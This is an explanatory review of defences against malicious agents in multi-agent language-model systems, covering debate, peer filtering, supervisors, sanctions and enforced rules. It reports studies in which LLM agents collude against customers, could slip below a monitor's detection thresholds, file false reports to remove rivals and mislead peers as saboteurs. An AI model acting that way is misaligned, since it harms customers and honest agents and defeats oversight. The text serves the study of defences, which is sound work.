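To decide whether a defence is worth using, an operator needs to know how much performance it saves when an adversary is present, P, and how much it loses when there is none, C. By the same reasoning as in the break-even rule, the defence helps on average if a, the share of tasks in which an adversary takes part, is high enough:

a > C / (P + C)

A defence that raises the task success rate by 20 percentage points under attack and lowers it by 2 points otherwise is worthwhile if adversaries take part in more than about 9 per cent of tasks. This assumes that a failed task does the same harm with or without an attack. If failures under attack are much worse, for example by putting malicious code into a product, the defence is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

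The warning in the number game has a large drawback by this test, since it lowered success by 16.3 points when nobody was malicious. Even if it had raised success under attack from zero to 100 per cent, it would have been worthwhile only if more than 14 per cent of groups contained an adversary. Berdoz and colleagues do not compare warned and reassured groups under attack, so how much the warning protects a group is unknown.

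According to Xu and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent, and that defences can contain them but often make the agents worse at coordinating. This loss of coordination is the "tax" in the title. The size of the loss probably depends on the defence, and some defences cause none.

Two later studies report results both with and without a malicious agent. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of model to a debate, and *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents judge their peers by past performance. Two others focus on protection, and their main results don't include a run of the defence without a malicious agent. In *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor removes suspect models,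 and in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents filter each other's answers.

The table gives one result from each study, with performance before and after adding the defence.

| Defence | Adversary present | No adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest outside model in a debate (Nilayam and colleagues) | correct answers later lost: 31% → 6% | final accuracy: 42% → 71% |
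| Judging peers by their record (Zhou and colleagues) | accuracy: 82% → 91% | accuracy: 82% → 85% |
| Scoring other agents' answers (Lee and colleagues) | accuracy: 10% with an older filter, 93% with the new one | not reported |
| Supervisor that removes suspects (Yang and colleagues) | accuracy: 26% → 75% | not in the main results |

The studies used different models, tasks and adversaries, so a bigger improvement in one row does not mean a better defence. The two defences for which the table gives both numbers seem to do no harm when all agents are honest, although each carries a risk that the table does not show.

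### Letting an outsider into a debate

Nilayam and colleagues ran debates in which three agents answered a question independently, then read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, which a different model may correct. But the different model may also be malicious and argue for a wrong answer, and whoever adds it may not know whether it is malicious.

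The next table gives the original agents' accuracy at the end of the debate, excluding the outsider's answers. The last column applies the break-even rule from the section on excessive distrust, with the debate among copies as the safe alternative.

| Original agents and test | No outsider | Honest outsider | Malicious outsider | Break-even probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 41% |
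| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 4% |
| Small Llama model, easier arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 66% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, an honest outsider raises accuracy by 29.3 points and a malicious one lowers it by 20.0, so including an outsider is worthwhile if it is more than 41 per cent likely to be honest. GPT-4.1 can accept almost any outsider, because a malicious one hardly affects its accuracy. The small Llama model gains little from an honest outsider and loses more to a malicious one, so it should be the most cautious of the three.

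Nilayam and colleagues calculate much lower thresholds for Llama-3.1-70B and the small model. By their measure, it is worth adding an outsider to the Llama-3.1-70B debate if the chance that it is honest exceeds 1.6 per cent. They measure the share of answers changed at the first revision that ended up wrong, which was 89 per cent without an outsider and 90 per cent with a malicious one. This measure makes the malicious outsider look almost harmless because it leaves out how often the agents changed their answers. With the malicious outsider, they did so in 44 per cent of cases instead of 12 per cent, so harmful changes rose from 11 to 40 per cent of all opportunities. Final accuracy includes this damage, so it is a better basis for deciding whom to admit.

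An honest outsider can also protect a debate that has a malicious member. Nilayam and colleagues took questions that every honest agent had answered correctly at the start and measured how often at least one of those agents was wrong by the end. For Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 14 per cent of questions when every agent was honest and on 31 per cent when one of the three copies was malicious. Replacing one of the two honest copies with an honest outsider cut the rate to 6 per cent. With GPT-4.1, the same replacement cut the rate from 9.1 to 5.4 per cent on hard maths problems and from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent on science problems.

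These figures probably overstate the protection because they count the outsider, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, among the honest agents. It may have been harder to mislead than the copy it replaced, so the combined figure could have improved even if the remaining copy was as easy to mislead as before. The attacks were also simple, in that the malicious agent committed to a wrong answer the others could check. A more elaborate argument did not make it consistently more harmful. Nilayam and colleagues caution that deception could work differently on tasks without checkable answers.

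Average accuracy can hide a malicious agent's effect, because the agent can hurt in some debates and help in others. When one of three GPT-4.1 agents was malicious, the honest ones finished with as many correct answers as in a debate with only honest agents. But in 78 cases, an honest agent ended up right in the all-honest debate and wrong in the one with a malicious agent, and in another 78 the reverse happened. Some debates got stuck on the malicious agent's answer. In others, its stubbornness apparently kept honest agents from talking themselves out of a correct one.

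### Judging the answer or its source

An agent that receives conflicting answers has to decide which to believe. One earlier filter, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that report being confident. This works when agents are mistaken but honest, since they may know when they are unsure, but a malicious agent can claim to be certain.

Lee and colleagues' filter, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores such claims. Each agent scores every answer, including its own, and discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own. It then reconsiders its answer using the rest, and repeats the process for six rounds. The method adapts the trimming filter to text, but ranks answers by how correct they seem instead of by size. A lone report of a fire could survive this filter if the other agents found it convincing.

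In the main experiments, a team had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one malicious one. On 100 maths problems, CP-WBFT reduced the accuracy of the strong agents from about 80 per cent to between 41 and 50 per cent, depending on which agents could talk to each other. With Self-Anchored Consensus, their accuracy ended within four percentage points of where it started.

Lee and colleagues also tested four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, together with three malicious agents on competition maths. Before any discussion, the four honest agents answered every problem correctly. Their accuracy fell to 10 per cent with CP-WBFT and to 93 per cent with Self-Anchored Consensus. The new filter was far better than the old one, but a simple majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents had the correct answer.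 The vote would also have been much cheaper. It needs one model call per agent, or seven in all, while Self-Anchored Consensus needs

n(1 + 2T)

calls for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 here.

Discussion may still be worthwhile when agents differ in ability. On another set of competition problems, weak agents gained between 3 and 15 points from Self-Anchored Consensus, while strong agents lost between 5 and 10. The strong agents would have scored higher if they had kept their first answers, but an agent may be unable to determine in advance whether it is one of them. Every experiment included a malicious agent, so the strong agents' losses could have come from the attack or from the influence of weaker agents. A run without a malicious agent would have helped to separate these two causes.

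The malicious agents were also fairly easy to catch, because their answers came from unrelated questions. A plausible wrong answer would be harder to score correctly. Lee and colleagues point out that the filter depends on each agent's ability to judge answers, and that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and stay wrong.

An agent that cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge who gave it. In Zhou and colleagues' method, an agent first reads how its peers answered earlier questions and writes a summary of how reliable each one is. It then sees the new question and the peers' answers. Zhou and colleagues separated the two steps because small models that saw everything at once mostly ignored the peers' past answers. These models did about as well when a peer that had always been right swapped roles with one that had always been wrong, so they had evidently not been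 relying on past performance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on eight models, each with four peers. In the non-adversarial setting, all the peers tried to answer correctly, but one was much stronger than the rest. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and three argued for wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, judging peers by their record raised average accuracy by 9.7 points in the adversarial setting and 2.5 points in the non-adversarial setting. These averages are for the version in which the agent names its most reliable peer and sees the peers' reasoning. On GPQA, a harder science test, accuracy rose by 6.6 points in the adversarial setting and fell by 0.3 points in the non-adversarial setting.

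The loss of 0.3 points is one answer out of 320, so on this evidence the method barely reduces accuracy when nobody is malicious. But the tests contained only 90 and 40 questions, and results for individual models vary a lot. Without adversaries, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 92.5 to 85 per cent on the science test, or three questions. The adversarial setting also suited the method unusually well, because it always included a peer that was never wrong, and a model that identified this peer could copy its answers.

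The main risk is that a peer with a good record turns malicious. When Zhou and colleagues had the reliable peer give wrong answers, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40 per cent. An agent that judges peers by their record is therefore vulnerable to the patient saboteur and the con-man described earlier. Scoring the answers themselves offers some protection, because the score does not depend on the peer's reputation. A careful agent could check answers itself where possible and otherwise use the peer's record.

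Zhou and colleagues also measured what happens when every peer is wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 64.9 per cent of a set of maths problems by itself. With two peers that showed their reasoning, it solved 86.5 per cent when one of them was right and 48.7 per cent when both were wrong. Consulting them would therefore improve its accuracy if at least one was right more than 43 per cent of the time. When the peers gave only their answers, the figures were 73.0 and 5.4 per cent, which raises this threshold to 88 per cent. These thresholds are rough because, judging from the percentages, the test seems to have had only 37 questions. Even so, asking partners to show their reasoning looks like an easy and useful precaution, at least when the agent can follow the argument well enough to find a mistake.

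### Removing suspect models

How a system combines models affects how much harm one malicious model can do. Yang and colleagues added a malicious model to a team of five honest ones in several kinds of system. In routing systems, the models don't discuss anything. A router sends each question to the model it rates most suitable, so a malicious model that gets the question controls the whole answer. The worst average losses in the two routing systems were 22 and 35 per cent. In systems where models exchange text, they were 5 and 7 per cent, since honest models can still reject what the malicious one writes.

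With one malicious model in the team, a system that averaged all the models' predictions for each next word showed no loss in performance on average. Averaging gives each model only a small influence, much as an agent limits what a liar can do by relying partly on its own starting value. But it often requires models with a similar internal design, which rules out many partners. When Yang and colleagues put five malicious models into the team, performance fell by 88 per cent on a test of whether models refuse inappropriate requests.

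Yang and colleagues tried to limit the damage in routing and text-based systems by having a supervisor score each model's first answers and exclude the lowest-scoring models. In one routing system, a malicious model had reduced accuracy on school maths from 74 to 26 per cent, and the supervisor brought it back to 75 per cent. Across all the tests, the study's defences restored about 95 per cent of the original performance on average, but only about 89 per cent on the test with inappropriate requests.

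Removing malicious models does not fully explain this recovery. In one text-based system, the team scored 64 per cent on a coding test before the attack, 66 per cent with a malicious model and 88 per cent once the supervisor was added. The malicious model had not lowered the score, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from excluding honest models that were bad at coding. The supervisor might improve an honest team in the same way. It might also exclude a specialist model that gives poor-looking first answers but is needed for a few difficult questions. Yang and colleagues would have to run the supervisor on the team without the malicious model to find out.

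Another of their defences, which works without a supervisor, probably does harm an honest team. It chooses at random between the router's two preferred models, so that a malicious first choice answers only some of the questions. On the coding test, a malicious model lowered the team's score from 89 to 84 per cent, and adding this defence lowered it further, to 72 per cent. The defence would pass over the router's first choice just as often if every model were honest, so most of that further loss would probably remain without an attacker.

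## How rules and sanctions can replace trust

Most defences for teams of language models try to identify the malicious member or the bad answer, and they do harm when they are wrong. A rule can make betrayal impossible, unprofitable or less damaging, so it can protect an agent that knows very little about its partner.

A software project that receives fixes from strangers could use all of these. It could deny outside programs access to passwords and the released product, ban contributors who submit malicious code, and require a deposit from every stranger to pay for any damage. A ban would not deter a saboteur that wants to do harm whatever the penalty, but the access limits would still restrict it, and its deposit would pay for some of the damage.

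### Preventing, deterring and compensating

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin et al., 2024) contrasts regimentation with regulated enforcement, in which agents can violate a norm but face consequences, such as sanctions.

Electronic institutions are the best-known form of regimentation. Such a system specifies the roles agents can take, the stages of their interaction and the messages each stage allows, but leaves the agents' inner workings to their owners (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026, *Institutional AI*). In an electronic auction, for example, the software might ignore any bid larger than the bidder's deposit, so that even a malicious bidder could not wreck the sale by bidding money it doesn't have.

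A constraint works on unfamiliar agents only if it is built into the environment the agents share. Yan and colleagues describe several designs in which an agent filters forbidden actions out of its own options. Owners can use such a filter to restrict their own agents, but the owner of an unfamiliar agent may have left it out.

Regimentation also requires the system to recognise a forbidden action before it happens. Software can easily check whether a bid exceeds a deposit, but it may miss malicious code hidden in a useful repair. A sanction only requires the violation to be detected afterwards, when the damage may have made it obvious. However, sanctions deter only agents with something to lose. Excluding an agent that was not deterred still prevents a second offence, unless the agent can return under another name.

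Experiments with Byzantine agents suggest that changing incentives has a modest effect on them. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) simulated networks of learning agents in which up to 10 per cent were Byzantine. A supervisor traced harmful events to the agents responsible, then changed those agents' rewards or modified their decision-making directly. This reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96 per cent of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9 per cent. Alqithami also proves that if intervening is expected to use resources, such as computing time, worth more than the adversary's expected gain, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. A group that deals with strangers would also usually lack the access to modify their decision-making.

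Compensation differs from a fine because the victim receives the money. When a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is fined 2 points for defecting against a cooperator, the betrayed cooperator still ends up with 0, so each player still has to trust the other. If the 2 points go to the betrayed cooperator instead, the payoffs become:

| Prisoner's Dilemma with compensation | Column cooperates | Column defects |
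|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Column does, so it no longer needs to trust Column. Even if Column's only aim is to lower Row's payoff, Row still gets 2 by cooperating. But this holds only if Column has the money and somebody makes it pay, so collecting a deposit in advance is safer than relying on a promise to pay.

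### When a rule is better than trust or refusal

Suppose again that an agent gains 2 from an honest partner and loses 8 to a malicious one. A rule pays the agent 6 after every betrayal, which cuts its loss to 2. The rule also costs the agent 0.35 per encounter, for example in fees to whoever holds the deposits. Before this fee, the break-even probability falls from 0.8 to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. If p is the probability that the partner is honest, the average results are

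trust without the rule: 2p − 8(1 − p) = 10p − 8

dealing under the rule: 2p − 2(1 − p) − 0.35 = 4p − 2.35

refusing: 0

Dealing under the rule is better than refusing when 4p is greater than 2.35, or p is above about 0.59. Trust without the rule is better than dealing under it when 10p − 8 is greater than 4p − 2.35, or p is above about 0.94. The agent should therefore refuse when fewer than 59 per cent of partners are honest, use the rule between 59 and 94 per cent, and rely on trust alone above that.

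| Honest partners | Trust alone | Under the rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −0.35 | refuse |
| 70% | −1.0 | 0.45 | use the rule |
| 85% | 0.5 | 1.05 | use the rule |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.45 | trust alone |
| 99% | 1.9 | 1.61 | trust alone |

The rule is most valuable at 80 per cent, where trust alone yields nothing on average and the rule yields 0.85. Above 94 per cent, the agent would give up 0.35 in every encounter to recover 6 in fewer than one in seventeen.

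Compensation improves the average result only if the betrayers pay for it. If the agents insure each other, each must pay an average of 6(1 − p) per encounter to cover the claims, so the average result is the same as with trust alone, minus the fee. Insurance may still be worthwhile for an agent that one betrayal would put out of business.

The calculation assumes that the rule does not change how partners behave, so p is the same with and without it. If 90 per cent of partners are honest, trust alone yields 1.0 and the rule yields 1.25. If the risk of losing a deposit also deters half of the betrayers, p rises to 0.95 and the rule yields 1.45. The rule could also make some partners behave worse, but it would still be better than trust alone if at least 84 per cent behaved honestly.

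A sanction that does not compensate the victim helps only if it changes behaviour. Suppose 85 per cent of partners are honest, 10 per cent are opportunists and 5 per cent are malicious. Trust alone yields 0.5 per encounter. A sanction that deters every opportunist raises this to 1.5, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.0 per encounter. If the dishonest 15 per cent are all malicious, the same sanction achieves nothing. A deposit that goes to the victim is both a sanction and compensation. After the 0.35 fee, it yields 1.45 if it deters the opportunists and 1.05 if the dishonest partners are all malicious and undeterred.

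Regimentation can be the best option when many partners are malicious. Suppose a restrictive system makes betrayal impossible but also blocks half the value of honest dealings. The agent then never loses, and averages p per encounter, where p is the share of partners who are honest. If using the system does not reduce the agent's payoff, this is better than compensation when fewer than about 78 per cent of partners are honest, and better than refusal as long as any are.

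### Trust in the controller

In their 1998 work on business alliances, Das and Teng distinguished trust in a partner from confidence that the partner will cooperate, whatever its motives. They held that trust and control contribute separately to confidence, so an agent that trusts a partner less can reach the same confidence by using more control.

In this account, control makes up for missing trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, agree that control can make up for missing trust in the partner, but argue that it requires other kinds of trust. An agent that relies on a rule has to trust the rule itself, whoever applies it, and any authority behind them.

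The example shows how much this matters. If 75 per cent of partners are honest, the agent gains 0.65 per encounter under the rule, but only if whoever holds the deposits always pays. If the holder pays only a share q of valid claims, the average result is

2 × 0.75 − (8 − 6q) × 0.25 − 0.35 = 1.5q − 0.85

The agent should then deal only if the holder pays more than about 57 per cent of claims. The holder may be easier to judge than the strangers because it handles many cases and agents can compare their experiences. But if it is dishonest, it can harm everyone who relies on it.

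A rule that controls an enforcer also needs someone to enforce it. In an example that Yan and colleagues wrote in their programming language for norms, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, she owes a fine, and an agent called Bob has two seconds to collect it. If Bob doesn't, he is to be removed from the system, but the example gives no one the duty of removing him. Agents can enforce rules on each other without a central authority, but then they have to trust each other as enforcers.

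Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that control can make a partner more reliable or less reliable. Control can increase trust by making the partner more willing or better able to do the work. They distinguish control meant to prevent violations from control meant to prevent damage after one occurs. The second kind is useful even when the partner's attitude doesn't improve.

Controls are especially useful at the start of a relationship, as in the model by Burnett and colleagues. They could also help the learner from the section on excessive distrust. After its first partner betrayed it, its estimate of its partners' honesty fell to 71 per cent, below the 80 per cent it needed. Under the compensation rule it needs only 59 per cent, so it would carry on and keep learning. After 28 honest partners in a row, its estimate would exceed 94 per cent, and it could apparently do without the rule.

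But the learner would know only how partners behave under the rule. If opportunists behave well to keep their deposits, the learner counts them as honest, and dropping the rule would let them exploit it. In Yamagishi's terms, it would mistake evidence of assurance for evidence of trustworthiness. It could avoid this by occasionally dealing with partners without the rule when little is at stake, although a patient saboteur would still behave well in these tests.

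### Trust and sanctions together

In *Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems*, Urbano tested Das and Teng's idea in a simulated market with 80 buyers and 120 suppliers. In each of 80 rounds, every buyer asked for proposals and signed a contract with a supplier. A supplier could fail to deliver because it lacked the ability, or it could deliberately break a contract to free its stock for a more attractive one. Some buyers used neither trust nor sanctions, some used one, and some used both. Buyers that used trust considered each supplier's record when choosing between proposals, and buyers that used sanctions wrote a penalty into the contract.

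The penalty made up the difference between the confidence a buyer wanted and the trust it already had:

sanction = required confidence − trust/4

Trust counts for only a quarter because Urbano thinks trust models usually rate partners too highly. The required confidence rises with the buyer's aversion to risk and with the contract's share of its business, and falls as its trust in the supplier rises. If a buyer has a risk aversion of 0.5 and puts all its business into one contract, the formula gives a sanction of 0.5 for a supplier the buyer does not trust at all and 0.2 for one with a trust score of 0.8.

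The table shows the share of contracts that suppliers fulfilled, averaged over 30 runs. Integrity varied between suppliers in the mixed market and was uniformly low or high in the others.

| Buyers use | Mixed suppliers | Low integrity | High integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.708 | 0.694 | 0.732 |
| sanctions | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.735 |
| trust | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.866 |
| both | 0.846 | 0.808 | 0.870 |

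In the mixed market, sanctions raised success by 0.013 whether or not buyers used trust. This fits Das and Teng's view that trust and control contribute separately. When integrity was low, sanctions raised success by 0.025 for buyers who used trust, but they made no statistically reliable difference when integrity was high.

Trust had a much larger effect, but mainly because it helped buyers avoid incompetent suppliers. In the mixed market, about 26 per cent of contracts failed through lack of ability when buyers ignored trust, and about 11 per cent when they relied on it alone. Buyers who relied on trust were betrayed more often, in 5.5 per cent of contracts instead of 2.8 per cent. They kept going back to the same suppliers, which had more contracts open at once and so more chances to break one. Urbano treats this as a bias in the model and recommends comparing the share of these chances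 that suppliers took. That share was 22 per cent with neither trust nor sanctions, 18 per cent with trust alone, 13 per cent with sanctions alone and 14 per cent with both.

Buyers that used both trust and sanctions achieved about the same deterrence as those that used only sanctions, but with much lighter penalties, averaging 0.096 instead of 0.230. The penalties were lighter partly because the formula lowers the sanction as trust rises, but the experiment shows that they were still enough.

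In most markets, buyers could therefore use trust to find capable partners and sanctions to discourage them from leaving for a better offer. But the suppliers in this market were opportunists who never broke a contract for one worth less to them than the old one plus the penalty, so a large enough sanction was bound to work. Urbano also acknowledges that the model of their behaviour has no empirical basis. The success rates exclude the cost of drafting and enforcing the contracts, which could easily outweigh a gain of one or two percentage points.

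### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

The easiest way to introduce a norm to language-model agents is to write it into their instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written prohibition with an enforced one in a market where two firms sold two products. In every round, each firm's agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could still raise prices by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The prohibitions targeted this kind of cooperation because it came at the expense of customers.

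In the first condition, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. The system could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits towards a lower fine. Every round, the agents received a notice of their current status and advice on how to improve it.

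Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three possible pairings between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50.0 per cent of runs without a rule, 44.4 per cent with the written prohibition and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The first two figures differ by only five runs, which could easily be chance. The table shows the average level of collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), when both firms used the same model.

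| Model | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The prohibition may have partly worked on Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the prohibition was in place. Enforcement lowered the average in all three cases and in all three mixed pairs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the penalties to meet the usual condition for deterrence, that the chance of a sanction times its size should be at least the extra profit from breaking the rule. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200 per round. A fine of 35 per cent of the $1,200 is $420, which deters the firm if at least 48 per cent of collusive rounds lead to a fine. A fine of 100 per cent deters it if at least 17 per cent do, so escalating fines can make up for imperfect detection.

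Even so, the threat of a fine did not keep most firms from offending. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The low level of collusion therefore came from repeated correction as well as deterrence. The notices may also have reduced collusion, because they gave agents regular feedback and advice that the written prohibition lacked. The experiment had no condition with notices but no fines, so their effects cannot be separated.

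The program also looked for collusion using much the same measures that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to score the results, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would look competitive both to the program and in the results. The researchers recognise this risk. The fines took away profit, which the agents wanted, so an agent that wanted to damage the market would have had less reason to respond to them.

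### Sanctions, contracts and mediators

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running on the same model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent chose between a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and punish each other, and a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6 and was shared equally among the group's members, including those that had contributed nothing. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

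If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back only 4.6, so it saves 15.4 by contributing nothing. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If it responds by contributing in full, each of the others gains 4.6 tokens per round for the one token they each spent. Each would still prefer to let the others punish, so a group of selfish agents may not punish at all.

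The table shows the results for some of the models and for people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, on which the game was based.

| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
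| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. Fear of punishment is therefore unlikely to explain its contributions, and the model may have been inclined both to contribute and to join the sanctioning group. Joining did not guarantee high contributions, since o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined but contributed only about half its tokens. A group that relies on rewards is also poorly protected against a saboteur, because withholding a reward doesn't stop the saboteur from taking its share of the fund.

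Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than other models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found that newer models defected in one-off games whether they used reasoning or not. But they told their agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no explicit goal, so the instructions may explain part of the change.

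Tewolde and colleagues tested six versions of language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They compared several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In one, agents could agree on a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did, as in the compensation table. In another, they could hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan was public. In both cases, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the agents voted on which one to use.

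A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. A player that delegates then gets 2 if its partner also delegates and 1 if its partner defects without delegating. Delegating never leaves a player worse off than defecting, so it can try to cooperate without trusting its partner.

The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulated population moved towards the best-performing models over 1,000 steps.

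| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game, no arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| New partner every round, with past moves visible | 23–32% | not measured |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation can be a stable outcome under a contract, a mediator or a sufficiently long repeated game, but universal defection also remains stable. The agents therefore still had to find and understand a good arrangement. GPT-4o earned only 24 per cent with a mediator, and sometimes chose at random to remain unpredictable even after recognising that another choice was always better. The agents also gained unequally under contracts. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than they would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet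 4.5 averaged 56 per cent.

These agents were trying to earn points for themselves, not to make the others fail. A malicious agent could refuse to sign the contract or use the mediator, but its refusal would warn the other player, who would still be free to defect or walk away.

### When malicious agents use the rule

Removing agents that break the rules can backfire when malicious agents can also report violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three environments in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. Half the agents were good and half were bad. One set of bad agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Every agent knew the rules and could report others for breaking them.

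In the marketing and chatbot environments, a system that removed every reported agent removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The bad agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the fishing environment, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because an agent that overfished reduced the catch of the agent that reported it.

Ye and Steinhardt then tested four ways to protect the system. In the simplest, a small language model checked each report before any agent was removed, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. A second version removed any agent whose report failed the check, including good agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker had rejected.

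The other two versions gave each reporter a reliability score, and low-scoring reporters had less influence on whether the system checked an agent. The better of the two penalised each false report more than the last:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report halves its score to 1/3, and it needs six valid reports to return to 2/3. After two false reports it needs 18 valid reports in total, and after three it needs 36. If the penalty stayed constant and equalled the credit for a valid report, an agent could keep filing false reports indefinitely by filing two valid ones for each. The escalating penalty prevents this, just as the AER model does with the con-man.

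The next table compares how well each version distinguished bad agents from good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns cover the bad agents trained on unrelated material, and the last shows each version's lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Response to reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
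|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Use reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Use scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot environment. But in the same environment, it did worse than random against the bad agents trained on unrelated material. Escalating penalties were less effective against the explicitly instructed agents but never did badly, so they are the safer choice when designers don't know what kind of malicious agent to expect.

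Every version except the first depends on the model that checks the reports. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive this model. If a malicious agent could make the model accept false reports, the system would remove honest agents and raise the malicious agent's reliability score.

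## How communities enforce norms through shared records

A contract or a system of fines needs someone to run it, but strangers can also enforce a norm among themselves if an agent that cheats one partner loses the cooperation of others it has never harmed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, give the example of medieval Maghribi traders, who had to rely on agents overseas. This kind of enforcement depends on how news of cheating spreads.

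### Punishment by contagion

In the simplest version of community enforcement, nobody needs to know who did what. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and a 1994 paper by Glenn Ellison study groups whose members pair off at random each round to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents do not recognise their partners and cannot see what happens in other pairs. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone from then on. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) explain that these defections spread the information that someone has broken the norm.

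The table shows how defection spreads through a group of 100 agents after one starts to defect. The number of defectors can at most double each round, and it grows more slowly when defectors meet each other.

| Rounds | Defectors at most | Defectors on average (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 64 | 49 |
| 7 | 100 | 74 |
| 8 | 100 | 93 |

With the payoffs from the model of trust-based cooperation, two cooperators get 1 each, an exploiter gets 2 while its victim loses 1, and two defectors get nothing. The first defector meets about six cooperators before they run out, so it earns about 13 in total. An agent that expects to stay for much longer than 13 rounds would earn more by cooperating, even if it never meets the same partner twice.

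The threat works only if victims carry it out. A victim that keeps cooperating slows the spread of defection and preserves some cooperation for itself, so a very harsh punishment can give it a reason to keep cooperating instead of punishing. Ellison solved this with a random public signal that occasionally ends the punishment. If agents are patient, the right frequency makes punishment mild enough for victims to carry out and harsh enough to deter the first defection. The signal also lets the group recover from an accidental defection.

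Pardons do not help against an agent that always defects, because that agent starts the contagion again after each one. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, quote Kandori's observation that contagion punishes innocent players and that a little noise can cause cooperation to collapse. They also quote Ellison's warning that contagion would fail if a single player were "crazy" and always defected. If each of 100 agents independently has a 5 per cent chance of being such a player, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that the group has none.

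### The bad-apples theorem

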